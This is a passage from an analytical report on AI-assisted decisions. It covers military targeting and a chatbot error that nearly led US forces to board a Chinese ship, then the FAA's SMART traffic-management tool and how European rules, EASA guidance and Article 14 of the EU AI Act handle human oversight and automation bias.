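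The military still classifies the number of strikes that Maven aided, so researchers cannot compare strikes that used the software with strikes that did not. They have to compare strikes from before and after it arrived, and anything else that changed at about the same time could account for the difference between the two periods.

The US carried out 48 strikes in Somalia during Barack Obama's eight years as president and 219 during Donald Trump's first four, a rise from six a year to about 55, according to The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault*. Total harm would have risen roughly ninefold even if each strike had remained as dangerous as before. Harm per strike is a fairer measure, but it also depends on whom the military attacks and how much risk to civilians commanders accept. Maven's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than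 better-known conflicts.

The death counts are disputed. In early 2020, US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from hundreds of airstrikes and raids over more than a decade, and The Intercept (2020) reported that Airwars' figures were far higher. The official count is too low to support a useful comparison, and changes in the quality of reporting from remote areas can distort comparisons based on outside reports.

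The Somalia analysis is therefore weak evidence that Maven caused more harm. It is better evidence against the claim that AI had already made US strikes safer, because a large improvement should have been visible in the data. The analysis also concerns an early version of Maven that mainly recognised objects in drone video. To judge the system that planners used against Iran, researchers would need a list of strikes with and without Maven's help, from the same months and against similar targets, which only the Pentagon can provide.

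## A chatbot's false intelligence report about a Chinese ship

Maven displayed a label for the school in Minab that had been wrong for years. In the spring of 2026, during the same war, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an error that AI itself had made. According to an intelligence report, the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Just before the operation, officials found that an analyst had used AI to produce the report and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

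*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, revealed the incident. It relied on four unnamed sources, and the military did not respond to requests for comment. Many outlets repeated the story, but they drew on the CNN article, so their agreement adds no evidence. Three senators have asked for investigations of this incident and the Minab strike. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, their letter also relied on public reports and referred only to a "potential" AI error.

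### From a cargo list to aircraft in the air

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises the sequence that CNN's sources described:

1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, based in Hawaii, had intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of goods on board.
2. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about it.
3. The chatbot's answer combined public information with secret signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and other electronic signals. It wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components.
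4. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, then circulated it.
5. The military prepared to intercept the ship.
6. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered the error.

In the passage of CNN's article that appears in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of them and another source said that military aircraft were in the air. A source also said that the report "almost started a war". Boarding a Chinese vessel could have led to a confrontation, but Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* points out that too little evidence is public to tell whether it would have.

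### What nobody has established

CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The difference may be small, since a former senior official described the internal tools as mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

Who chose the evidence matters more. Ynetnews reported that the chatbot combined public information with intelligence from government databases, while The Indian Express reported that the analyst supplied both. An analyst who picks the documents knows what the answer should be based on. If the software searched for them, the analyst may never have seen the record that caused the error.

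The cargo is also unknown, so it is hard to say what kind of mistake the chatbot made. It may have mistaken an ordinary industrial part for a nuclear one, as a hurried person might, or described something that was not on the manifest. Checking the manifest would immediately expose an invented item, but recognising a misclassified part could require an engineer.

Accounts of how officials found the error give more detail than the evidence supports. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts, and Perfil reports that officials returned to the original data and found inconsistencies. The CNN passage on Slashdot says only that officials "dug deeper". Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that CNN's report does not explain how they found the error. If it was caught because one officer happened to be suspicious, rather than through a compulsory check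 before every boarding, the next false report might get through.

### How a guess can become an accepted fact

Neither the chatbot's answer nor the finished report is public, so nobody outside the military knows how cautiously either was worded. An invented example shows how caution can be lost between the answer and the report. Suppose the manifest lists 12 vacuum pumps, which have many industrial uses but can also be used in a uranium enrichment plant.

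| Stage | Wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | 12 vacuum pumps | Nothing |
| Chatbot's answer | The pumps are consistent with uranium enrichment | Their ordinary uses |
| Formatted report | The ship is carrying enrichment equipment | The words "consistent with", and the chatbot's role |
| Spoken briefing | The ship is carrying parts for nuclear weapons | The pumps |

No single change in this chain is very large, but a commander who hears the last version has no way to recover the first.

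Part of the problem is that a chatbot can write as fluently about an unfamiliar topic as about a familiar one, whereas a person who is out of their depth often hesitates or leaves gaps. A language model builds its answer by repeatedly predicting which token, a word or piece of a word, is likely to come next. *The Dangers of Overreliance* (Clark, 2025), a commentary by a former intelligence officer for special operations units, notes that these pieces can be syllables or smaller. A false sentence can be just as likely as a true one, and researchers call a false but credible statement produced this way a hallucination.

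The official format then added authority, because military decision-makers are used to trusting standard intelligence reports. An analyst has normally weighed the evidence before filling one in, but AI can produce the same document in seconds whether or not anyone has done so. If the analyst gave the AI only the earlier findings, it could improve the prose but had no other information to check the cargo against.

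Provenance is the record of where information came from and what people or software have done to it since. A reader needs it to tell whether "nuclear components" was an entry on the manifest, an intercepted remark or a chatbot's inference. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers were failing to question or explain their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident while knowing less about where the data came from.

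The officials who received the report treated it as regular intelligence and learned of the AI's role only when they looked closer, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Keating calls the incident a textbook case of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, although nobody has said what checks the analyst made. It does not describe the officials well, because they thought they were trusting a colleague. Training commanders to be sceptical of AI would not have helped them, because they had no reason to think AI was involved.

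A human analyst could have misread the same manifest, and the public evidence cannot show whether this analyst would have read it correctly without the chatbot. AI may still make such errors more common by helping analysts produce more reports, faster. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that the technology puts analysts under pressure to publish quickly, and that younger colleagues who have grown used to it may check its output less. One source said the error about the ship was not an isolated case.

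### Why a chatbot can answer the same question differently

An analyst who doubts an answer can ask again, but the second answer may differ from the first. This inconsistency affects how well anyone can test such a tool or check its answers. The reports do not show that it caused the error about the ship. Nobody has said whether the analyst asked more than once, and the chatbot might have given the same wrong answer every time.

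One cause is deliberate randomness. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that after "The pumps are for" the model gives "industrial" 60 percent and "nuclear" 40 percent. Four times in ten the answer will continue with "nuclear", and since each new token depends on the ones before it, the rest of the answer will tend to support that choice.

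A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, it squares probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to get 0.36 and 0.16, then rescales them to about 0.69 and 0.31. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking the most likely token approaches one. Always picking that token is called greedy decoding.

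Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, but it may not. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add them can change the total. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference this small can change which one the model picks.

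*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (the number of requests a server handles together), and found that the answers changed with the combination. Calculating with 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits than the usual 16-bit ones, removed nearly all of the variation in the model's probabilities. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives an example in which one run picks "eggs" as the next word and another picks "butter". Because busy servers group requests from many users, the answer an analyst gets could depend on how many other people are using the system. Engineers can make the output identical from run to run, but this has drawbacks.

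Wording is another source of variation. *Measured or Real?* (2026) asked small language models 2,365 easy science questions in 32 ways, varying the wording, the order of the options and the number of solved examples in the prompt. One model's accuracy varied by 26 percentage points, mainly because of the number of examples, and a similar model's varied by 8 points, mainly because of the wording. Both models are far smaller than current chatbots, so these figures should not be applied to the tool in the ship incident. The paper also found that testing with a single version of the prompt was a fairly poor guide to which questions would be difficult for a model, but averaging over all 32 versions was reliable.

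An analyst's wording can also suggest an answer. A chatbot is more likely to look for a weapons connection if asked "Could these parts be used in a nuclear weapons programme?" than if asked "What are these parts used for?", which could simply produce a list of ordinary uses. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an opinion piece which argues that AI can amplify its users' biases because their beliefs shape their questions. During a war over Iran's nuclear ambitions, an analyst might easily have asked the leading question, but the analyst's actual question is not public.

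Finally, a provider may update the model behind a product without announcing it, so a unit that tested a chatbot in March could be using a different model under the same name in May. Even if the model stays the same, new processors, drivers or software libraries can change its output.

### How consistent current models are

Run-to-run variation can be small. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), researchers had an AI grade transcripts of oral exams in which students explained their programs, then regrade 50 of them five times with the same instructions and settings. For 44 transcripts, the five new scores fell within 5 points of each other. For the other six, they differed by 6 to 12 points, because a half-point change on one answer could push the average into another band of the scoring table. A decision to board a ship has a similar threshold, and a slight change in how likely it seems that the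 ship is carrying the suspected cargo could tip it either way. The repeats measured only how consistent the scores were, so a grader that was always too harsh would also have done well.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test Google researchers built from 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. Conventional tests usually record how often a model is right on one try, or whether it succeeds at least once in several. This test also records how often it is consistently right across repeated tries and variants.

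The five best of the 18 models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success, their average fell to 86 percent, ranging from about 81 to 92. All five scored 100 percent when one success in several tries was enough, so they could solve these problems but did not do so every time. Across all 18 models, the gap between the most lenient and the strictest measure ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

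These figures probably overstate how often the models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues left out questions that all five models answered correctly in all four tries. Pictures also accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, which might matter more if the ship's manifest was a scanned page than if it was typed text. But identifying a part with several possible uses is harder than counting mugs, and the analyst had no correct answer to check the chatbot's against.

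Even a very accurate chatbot will make mistakes if people use it enough. Suppose it is right 98 percent of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that 50 answers are all correct is 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, so the chance of at least one error is about 64 percent.

| Number of queries | Chance of at least one error at 98% accuracy | At 99.9% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 18% | 1% |
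| 50 | 64% | 5% |
| 200 | 98% | 18% |

Real errors are often related. If the 50 queries all concern one ship and the chatbot has misidentified its cargo, many of the answers may be wrong together. Related errors don't change the average of one wrong answer per 50 queries, but they make the chance of at least one error lower than 64 percent. An analyst who gets one wrong answer is then likely to get others that support it.

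The Pentagon's AI strategy, announced in January 2026, aims to give its three million military and civilian personnel access to leading models. If one in a hundred of them asked ten questions a day, a chatbot that was right 98 percent of the time would give about 6,000 wrong answers daily. Most would do no harm, but some could end up in reports that other people act on.

### Source links

If each claim linked to its original record, a reader could check the ship's manifest without relying on the chatbot. This remedy deals most directly with lost provenance, but it works only if the links stay intact when AI reformats the text and if someone opens them before acting. Any reader without clearance to see a secret source would need a colleague with access to check it.

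A link can also make a false claim more convincing, as plausible sources seemed to do in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues. A link to a genuine manifest listing vacuum pumps would not show that the pumps are for a weapons programme. The report should therefore separate what the manifest lists from what the analyst or the chatbot infers from it.

### Repeated queries

Asking a chatbot the same question several times exposes errors that appear in only some of its answers. If it identifies the cargo as nuclear parts twice and as farm machinery three times, the analyst knows something is wrong. But agreement among the answers is much weaker evidence that they are right.

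An analyst might put 10,000 yes-or-no questions to a chatbot that is right 98 percent of the time, asking each question three times and accepting the majority answer. How much the repetition helps depends on how the errors arise.

| Pattern of errors | Wrong with one query | Wrong with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 200 | 12 |
| Half at random, half on the same questions every time | 200 | 103 |
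| All on the same questions every time | 200 | 200 |

In the first row, the majority is wrong only if the chatbot errs at least twice in three tries, which has a probability of 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012. In the last row, the chatbot lacks some fact or has learned a false one, so asking again produces the same mistake. For example, it might always read an abbreviation on the manifest as the name of a nuclear component. An analyst who sees three matching answers may then be more confident than after seeing one. Making the chatbot's output identical from run to run would not help either, because it would repeat the error.

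Rephrasing the question or asking a different model could reveal some of these errors, but it will not reveal a mistake that both models learned from similar training material or took from the same false record. The opinion piece summarised by HeadTopics warns that intelligence agencies may come to rely on the same underlying models, so that several assessments agree because they share one source. Their agreement would then be false confirmation, like that of the displays on the *Royal Majesty*.

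### Stated uncertainty

A chatbot could attach a confidence level to each conclusion. This helps if the levels are well calibrated, meaning that about 70 percent of the conclusions given 70 percent confidence turn out to be true. But a model can also assign high confidence to a false conclusion. As Perfil notes, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology warned in 2024 that generative AI can make false statements with apparent confidence.

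A precise figure can also hide the reasons for doubt. According to the piece summarised by HeadTopics, President Obama's advisers looked at much the same evidence in 2011 and gave different estimates of whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. In the piece's hypothetical, an AI merges their views into a probability of 63.7 percent. The president would then have had a more exact number but would not have seen where the advisers disagreed. For the ship, "probably nuclear, because the pump model matches one used in enrichment" would be more useful than "80 percent", because an engineer could check the pump model. Either statement protects the reader only if it is kept when the text is rewritten as a standard report.

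### AI labels on reports

With a label, the officials would have known earlier that AI had helped write the report, and they might have checked it before aircraft were in the air. A label is easy to add, but if most reports come to involve AI, a general label will appear on nearly all of them and readers will learn to ignore it.

The label also has to specify how AI was used, because correcting grammar carries little risk, while identifying cargo determines the report's content. From a label such as "AI identified the cargo; no specialist has confirmed it", an officer would know exactly what to check. The label isn't evidence about the cargo, so its value depends on someone having the time and access to look.

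Source links are the most valuable of the four remedies, provided a qualified person must open them before forces act. The other three mainly help that person decide which claims to check first. Joint testing with manifests that the chatbot consistently misreads would show how many false claims still reach the final decision.

### Rules and the people to enforce them

According to Ynetnews, US officials said that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under inconsistent safety standards. No single set of rules defines how to verify AI-generated information before people act on it. The three senators called for professional standards that would ensure no circulated intelligence contains AI-generated errors. No standard can guarantee that, and human analysts have never met an equivalent standard for their own errors. A rule requiring someone to check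 the central claim against the original source would be easier to follow and audit.

The Pentagon may struggle to enforce even a modest rule. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. The review covered weapons and decision tools, so it does not show how analysts use chatbots. But the division that helps teach staff the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

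## Air traffic management: the FAA's SMART system and Europe's rules for teaming

On 21 September 2026 the FAA began using an AI system called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) at the three main airports around Washington. On 10 November it extended the system to all 22 centres that manage high-altitude traffic across the country. Unlike the officials who nearly acted on the false report about a Chinese ship, the people who receive SMART's advice know that it comes from AI, and several of them review it before anyone acts on it.

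The arrangement protects passengers only if the reviewers can tell good advice from bad, and the FAA has published no evidence on whether they can. European regulators have written much more about how people and AI should work together in aviation, but they also have not decided what proof to require.

### Traffic managers and controllers

A controller watches aircraft on a radar display and instructs pilots, minute by minute, so that no two aircraft come too close. A traffic manager looks at the airspace as a whole, often hours ahead, and may hold departures on the ground or send flights around a storm. SMART is a tool for traffic managers. Phillip Buckendorf, who runs its developer, Air Space Intelligence, stressed the difference between the two roles in KUNR's radio interview *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* and said that the software does the calculation and the traffic manager decides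 whether to take its advice.

SMART draws on about 200 streams of data, including airline schedules, weather, airport capacity, runway closures and the number of controllers on duty. It predicts where traffic will exceed what an airport or a stretch of airspace can handle, suggests routes and departure times that would avoid the problem, and updates both as the day goes on. A fact sheet, the FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes the system as a planning layer that works alongside existing ones. It uses predictive machine learning, not the generative kind behind chatbots, according to Davis (2026), in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*

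AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* sets out how a recommendation travels:

1. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the system's output and forward scheduling recommendations.
2. The recommendations go to the FAA's national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which sends them on to individual air traffic facilities.
3. Managers at each facility decide whether to carry them out.
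4. Controllers keep the aircraft apart, whatever the managers have decided.

FAA head Bryan Bedford described another use of SMART to a House subcommittee on 1 December. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*, the agency is validating the tool with airlines to help them find better routes for the flight plans they submit. Here, an airline's planner makes the first choice, before the plan reaches the FAA.

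SMART would probably be Level 1B on EASA's scale, because it supports a decision that a person makes. The FAA says nothing SMART produces takes effect without approval.

### How a schedule can change a controller's work

Nobody has published data on how SMART affects controllers, so we can only infer its effects from how the work is organised. The most likely effect is on the number of aircraft a controller has to handle at once.

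Controllers divide the sky into blocks called sectors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 aircraft an hour cross a sector and each takes 12 minutes. On average the sector then contains 60 × 12/60 = 12 aircraft. If traffic managers accept a recommendation that sends ten more flights an hour through it, the average rises to 14. The controller must keep every pair of aircraft safely apart, and the number of pairs rises from 12 × 11/2 = 66 to 14 × 13/2 = 91, an increase of 38 percent for 17 percent more traffic. Most pairs are at different heights or far apart, so the controller's work does not grow in proportion to the number of pairs, but it can grow faster than the traffic.

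*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* also treats safety and capacity as competing objectives in European air traffic management, because putting more aircraft into a sector or reducing the distance between them may strain controllers.

SMART's data include staffing so that a good forecast can avoid overloading a sector. A forecast that is wrong but looks normal is a harder problem. If the staffing data show two people working a sector when one has gone home ill, the recommended route looks as sensible on the screen as any other. The local manager can see who is in the room, but the specialists in Washington and the command centre staff would have little chance of noticing the error, because they are hundreds of miles away and may be looking at the same staffing figure.

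That makes the last of the three reviews the most valuable, since it is the most likely to bring in information that SMART does not have. It may also be the hardest stage at which to reject a recommendation, because two other offices have already passed it and only a manager who rejects it has to explain a delay. The reviewers of the Minab target had a similar difficulty, because each stage increased confidence without adding facts.

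The extra flights may arrive hours after the decision that sent them. The controller still has full authority over the aircraft and can slow them, turn them or ask for the flow to stop, but has to do so while handling the traffic already there. The controller may not know that software suggested the route.

The effect could just as well be good. If SMART spreads traffic more evenly, controllers will face fewer sudden peaks. Bedford told the subcommittee about a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National Airport to divert. Diversions make work for controllers at short notice, and he said SMART's weather forecasts could have helped planners find routes around the storm.

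### The case for SMART and the objections to it

The FAA argues that much of today's congestion comes from poor planning. Airlines and the agency work from different data on different timetables, so they may discover a conflict between their plans only when a flight is at the gate, taxiing or in the air. A shared forecast would let them find it while there is still time to adjust. Buckendorf adds that traffic managers use software from the 1980s and that the map apps on their phones often predict better. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* reported that Airlines for America, which represents the major carriers, welcomed the system.

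Officials have also played down the risks of SMART. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called it essentially "dumb AI", according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reported that the tool's purpose is to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. But the FAA's fact sheet says that SMART helps controllers separate aircraft, though they remain responsible for doing so. If smoother traffic makes separation easier, badly planned traffic can make it harder, so SMART needs safety testing even if its purpose is efficiency.

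The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said that it had not been involved in the design, testing or implementation of SMART and so could not speak to its effect on the workforce. This means that the FAA went ahead without the union representing controllers, who are best placed to say which route changes create extra work. The statement dates from the launch and does not show that nobody tested the system, as Nelson points out in *The FAA Expanded Its AI Air Traffic Tool to All 22 Centers*. Dave Riley, a retired controller, thought the fears about AI were exaggerated and called SMART another tool in the toolbox, but he doubted that it would do much about the larger problem, a shortage of thousands of controllers.

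House Democrats have pressed the FAA over SMART since the day it launched. Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, asked the agency to suspend the system immediately. In a letter of 9 October, more than two dozen members called for a pause until the FAA had answered questions about safety testing, training and oversight. They had heard that some frontline staff learned of the launch only days before or not at all, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*. On 13 October, 23 members asked the Government Accountability Office for an audit. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports that they also questioned the decision to hold a trial in Washington's crowded airspace.

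One of their worries was that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". This fits a chatbot better than a forecasting model. The corresponding danger with SMART is a plausible but wrong number, such as a capacity of 40 arrivals an hour at an airport where fog will soon allow only 25. Reviewers may find such an error harder to spot than a made-up runway.

### What the FAA has published about testing

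The FAA planned to evaluate SMART for 90 days but expanded it after 50. Two weeks later, 24 House Democrats wrote that they had received no substantive information showing that anyone had properly validated the system first. They also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. The agency declined to comment to reporters and said it would answer the lawmakers directly.

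| What lawmakers asked | What officials have said in public |
|---|---|
| Did anyone validate SMART before the expansion? | Testing in phases, staff training and assessments took place; no results given |
| What standard did it have to meet? | Bedford named no benchmark when a member asked him on 1 December |
| Who checks its safety? | A safety officer works within the project |
| What happens if it fails or goes offline? | It is separate from the systems that controllers use |
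| Who answers for a recommendation that contributes to an accident? | People make all the decisions |

Bedford said the FAA expanded SMART early because airlines and others wanted to try it on routes outside the capital region. That demand is a reason to evaluate the tool quickly, but it cannot replace the evaluation. Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, found the assurances insufficient. He said that if SMART really left controllers' work unchanged, the aviation unions should be saying so, but they were saying the opposite.

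The only public performance figures measure efficiency. Between its launch and 10 November, SMART helped reroute 180 flights, fewer than four a day. This saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight, or 30 hours of flying time in total. The figures don't include how many recommendations the reviewers rejected or why. A rejection rate near zero could mean that the advice was excellent or that the reviewers had stopped examining it, and only a check of the advice itself could show which.

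The 180 flights are also too few to show much about rare errors. Under the statistical rule of three, if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. Even if all 180 reroutes went smoothly, a harmful recommendation could occur as often as once in 60 (3/180). The FAA may well have better evidence from simulations or from running SMART on past traffic, but it has not released any.

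### The November ground stop

On Friday 13 November, three days after the expansion, the FAA halted flights nationwide for nearly five hours, disrupting travel for an estimated 1.5 million passengers. SMART was suspected as the cause, but both the FAA and Air Space Intelligence denied that it was responsible, according to Boston 25 News' *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop*.

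WUWM's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) describes Bedford's later, detailed explanation. A technician from the contractor L3Harris tried and failed to install communications equipment in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. He returned on 13 November and did not realise that the fibre-optic line he was connecting had a fault. The fault kept him from configuring a router properly, but he forced the change through, and a backup copper line then flooded the network with signals until it shut down. L3Harris instead emphasised an incompatibility between two types of router.

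The denial is credible. The two accounts differ over what went wrong in the telecommunications network, but neither involves SMART, and the trouble in Arkansas began almost three weeks before the system went nationwide. Some controllers did not believe the first official explanation. *'Duffy Lied'* (Wilkins, 2026) relays a reporter's account of conversations with 60 controllers, who doubted that anyone would do such repair work on a busy Friday afternoon. Their doubts about the timing are not evidence against SMART.

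Duffy himself defended SMART by saying that it "is not even plugged in", in the same week that the FAA announced its use in the airspace of all 22 centres. He may have meant that it has no direct connection to the control system, which is how the FAA put it, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*. The lack of a direct connection prevents faulty software from crashing the network, but bad advice can still reach the control system through the people who accept it.

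### Controllers whose aid missed a conflict

The best-known experiment on advice of this sort in air traffic control tested controllers, not traffic managers, and an aid that looked for aircraft on course to come too close. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, recruited experienced, fully qualified controllers for two simulations. (Parasuraman also helped to devise the four-stage model of automation.)

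The study was set in Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots would choose their own heading, height and speed and take the main responsibility for staying clear of one another. Controllers would manage the flow of traffic and step in only if two aircraft came closer than a set distance. Metzger and Parasuraman wanted to know whether an automated aid would reduce controllers' workload, and what would happen when the aid was wrong.

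| | The aid | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | Reliable | Controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload |
| Experiment 2 | Inaccurate | Controllers detected a particular conflict better without the aid than with it |

The second experiment shows that the same kind of aid can leave qualified professionals worse off than no aid when they most need to spot a conflict themselves. An organisation that ran only the first experiment would have missed this and bought the aid. The result comes from one conflict in a simulation, so it establishes that this can happen but is little guide to how often. Under Free Flight, controllers also no longer directed each aircraft, which removed much of what keeps them engaged. An aid might do less harm to controllers who still give instructions.

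SMART works hours ahead, and its "conflicts" are mostly clashes between plans and capacity, so the result does not carry over directly, but it does suggest what to test. Researchers could give traffic managers a day's schedule in which SMART has missed an overloaded sector, and compare them with managers who plan the same day without SMART. Controllers could then work the traffic that each group produced. This would extend joint testing to people who don't use the software.

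### What EASA asks of a human-AI team

EASA has gone further than the FAA in setting out what a developer should show about the people who use an AI system. Its March 2024 guidance, a concept paper, is not binding, but it tells companies what the agency expects to look for while formal rules are being prepared.

| Subject | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Explanations | Work out which outputs need explaining; present each explanation clearly, at a time and level of detail that suit the task; give more on request |
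| Sharing of tasks | Support a common understanding of the situation; in collaboration, let the system propose or accept a change in who does what |
| Degraded performance | Monitor the inputs and the confidence of the outputs; tell the user about unsafe conditions in time to act |
| Human error | Make errors in using the system unlikely, and design it to tolerate those that still occur |

EASA expects more of a system as its role grows. A Level 1B tool like SMART would mainly have to explain its outputs and report its limits. The demands on shared tasks apply at Level 2, where EASA wants a system to identify weak plans, give reasons for better ones and consider the user's case for an alternative. In an emergency, it should provide its diagnosis, its recommended solution and the likely consequences.

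EASA wants explanations to let users judge whether an output is appropriate, not just describe how the software works. This is the right aim, but it is hard to meet. In the Ohio State experiment, highlighting the relevant data did not protect nurses from a misleading prediction, even though the display would have looked like a good explanation to anyone who inspected it. A developer can satisfy a reviewer that an explanation is clear and timely without finding out whether it helps users reject a wrong answer.

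The requirement to warn of degraded performance most directly addresses silent failure. A developer has to define the conditions in which the system should work, such as the range of traffic and weather its training data covered, and monitor whether the system is still operating within them. A SMART-like tool facing the worst storm in its records could then warn the traffic manager that its forecast was unreliable. The monitor would still miss out-of-date staffing figures unless it also checked the date and source of the data.

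EASA expects developers to consider the user from the start of the design and to provide evidence that the user and the AI can work together. Its human factors guidance does not set a minimum standard for how well people perform when the AI is wrong, so an applicant could run its trials mostly on days when the system does well and report a good average.

### From guidance to rules

NPA 2025-07, proposed in November 2025, would turn much of the concept paper into formal specifications. It covers Levels 1 and 2, and systems that learn from labelled or unlabelled data. It addresses human factors, ethics, and the quality of the data and the training process. The proposed third issue of the concept paper extends the guidance to Level 3.

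The specifications in NPA 2025-07 are general, and EASA scheduled a second proposal for 2026 to fit them into the rules for particular fields, such as aircraft design, airline operations and air traffic management. Starting with general specifications makes sense because it keeps each field from inventing its own terms, but it leaves the hardest decisions for last. For example, "tell the user in time to act" is easy to agree on, but it may mean two seconds for a pilot on final approach and two hours for a traffic manager.

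### The FAA's advice against treating AI as a person

The FAA published its own plan in 2024, the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. One of its guiding principles is to avoid personifying AI, or treating it as if it were human, because doing so can confuse responsibility. Aviation law places duties on pilots, controllers, manufacturers and airlines, and a developer who describes a system as a co-pilot may blur who is responsible for what it does. The FAA prefers to treat AI as a tool whose designers must show that it is safe.

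This is close to Shneiderman's objection to the word "teammate", and it seems to conflict with EASA, which can imagine a virtual co-pilot that talks. In practice the difference is smaller, because EASA does not give its virtual co-pilot any legal responsibility, and both agencies would have to ask what the human pilot does when the machine is wrong. They approach that question differently, since a regulator who thinks of a team starts with how its members work together, while one who thinks of a tool starts with whether the tool meets its specification.

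The public defence of SMART shows the weakness of the second approach. Officials have repeatedly said that SMART is a tool, that it cannot control an aircraft and that a human always decides. These statements appear to be true and establish who is responsible, but they don't establish how often traffic managers will accept a bad recommendation, which depends on people as well as software. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a developer could meet every EASA expectation about dialogue and shared awareness and still build a persuasive system that is often wrong.

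The roadmap more usefully separates AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning in use. A regulator can test the first kind once and know that the same software will be running next year, but the second kind may change after the test. The people who use either kind also change, as the Polish colonoscopy results suggest, so a trial in a system's first weeks of use cannot show how carefully reviewers will check its advice after a year in which that advice has been good.

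### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains a general rule on human oversight. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
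- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- intervene or stop the system safely

Oversight measures must match the risk, and the developer can build them into the product or specify them for the organisation that uses it. A separate article requires that organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

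Article 14 was due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

Article 14 applies only indirectly to aircraft and air traffic equipment that fall under EASA's basic regulation. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules about AI that serves a safety function. NPA 2025-07 is part of Europe's plan for doing this, so what counts as "effective oversight" in practice for pilots and controllers will depend largely on what EASA accepts as proof.

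Critics object that such rules require oversight without requiring anyone to test whether it works. The policy scholar Ben Green made this argument before the Act passed, after surveying 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask, and that the policies can make faulty algorithms look acceptable because a human is formally in charge. He proposed requiring agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to show evidence that people can oversee it.

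A company could, for example, satisfy the item on automation bias with a paragraph in the manual and a training slide, but the experiments with Skitka's students and Volvo's drivers showed that awareness is a weak remedy. A stop button is limited too, because it helps only someone who already suspects that something is wrong. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* could have switched to manual as the ship steered itself towards the shoals, but they didn't suspect a problem.

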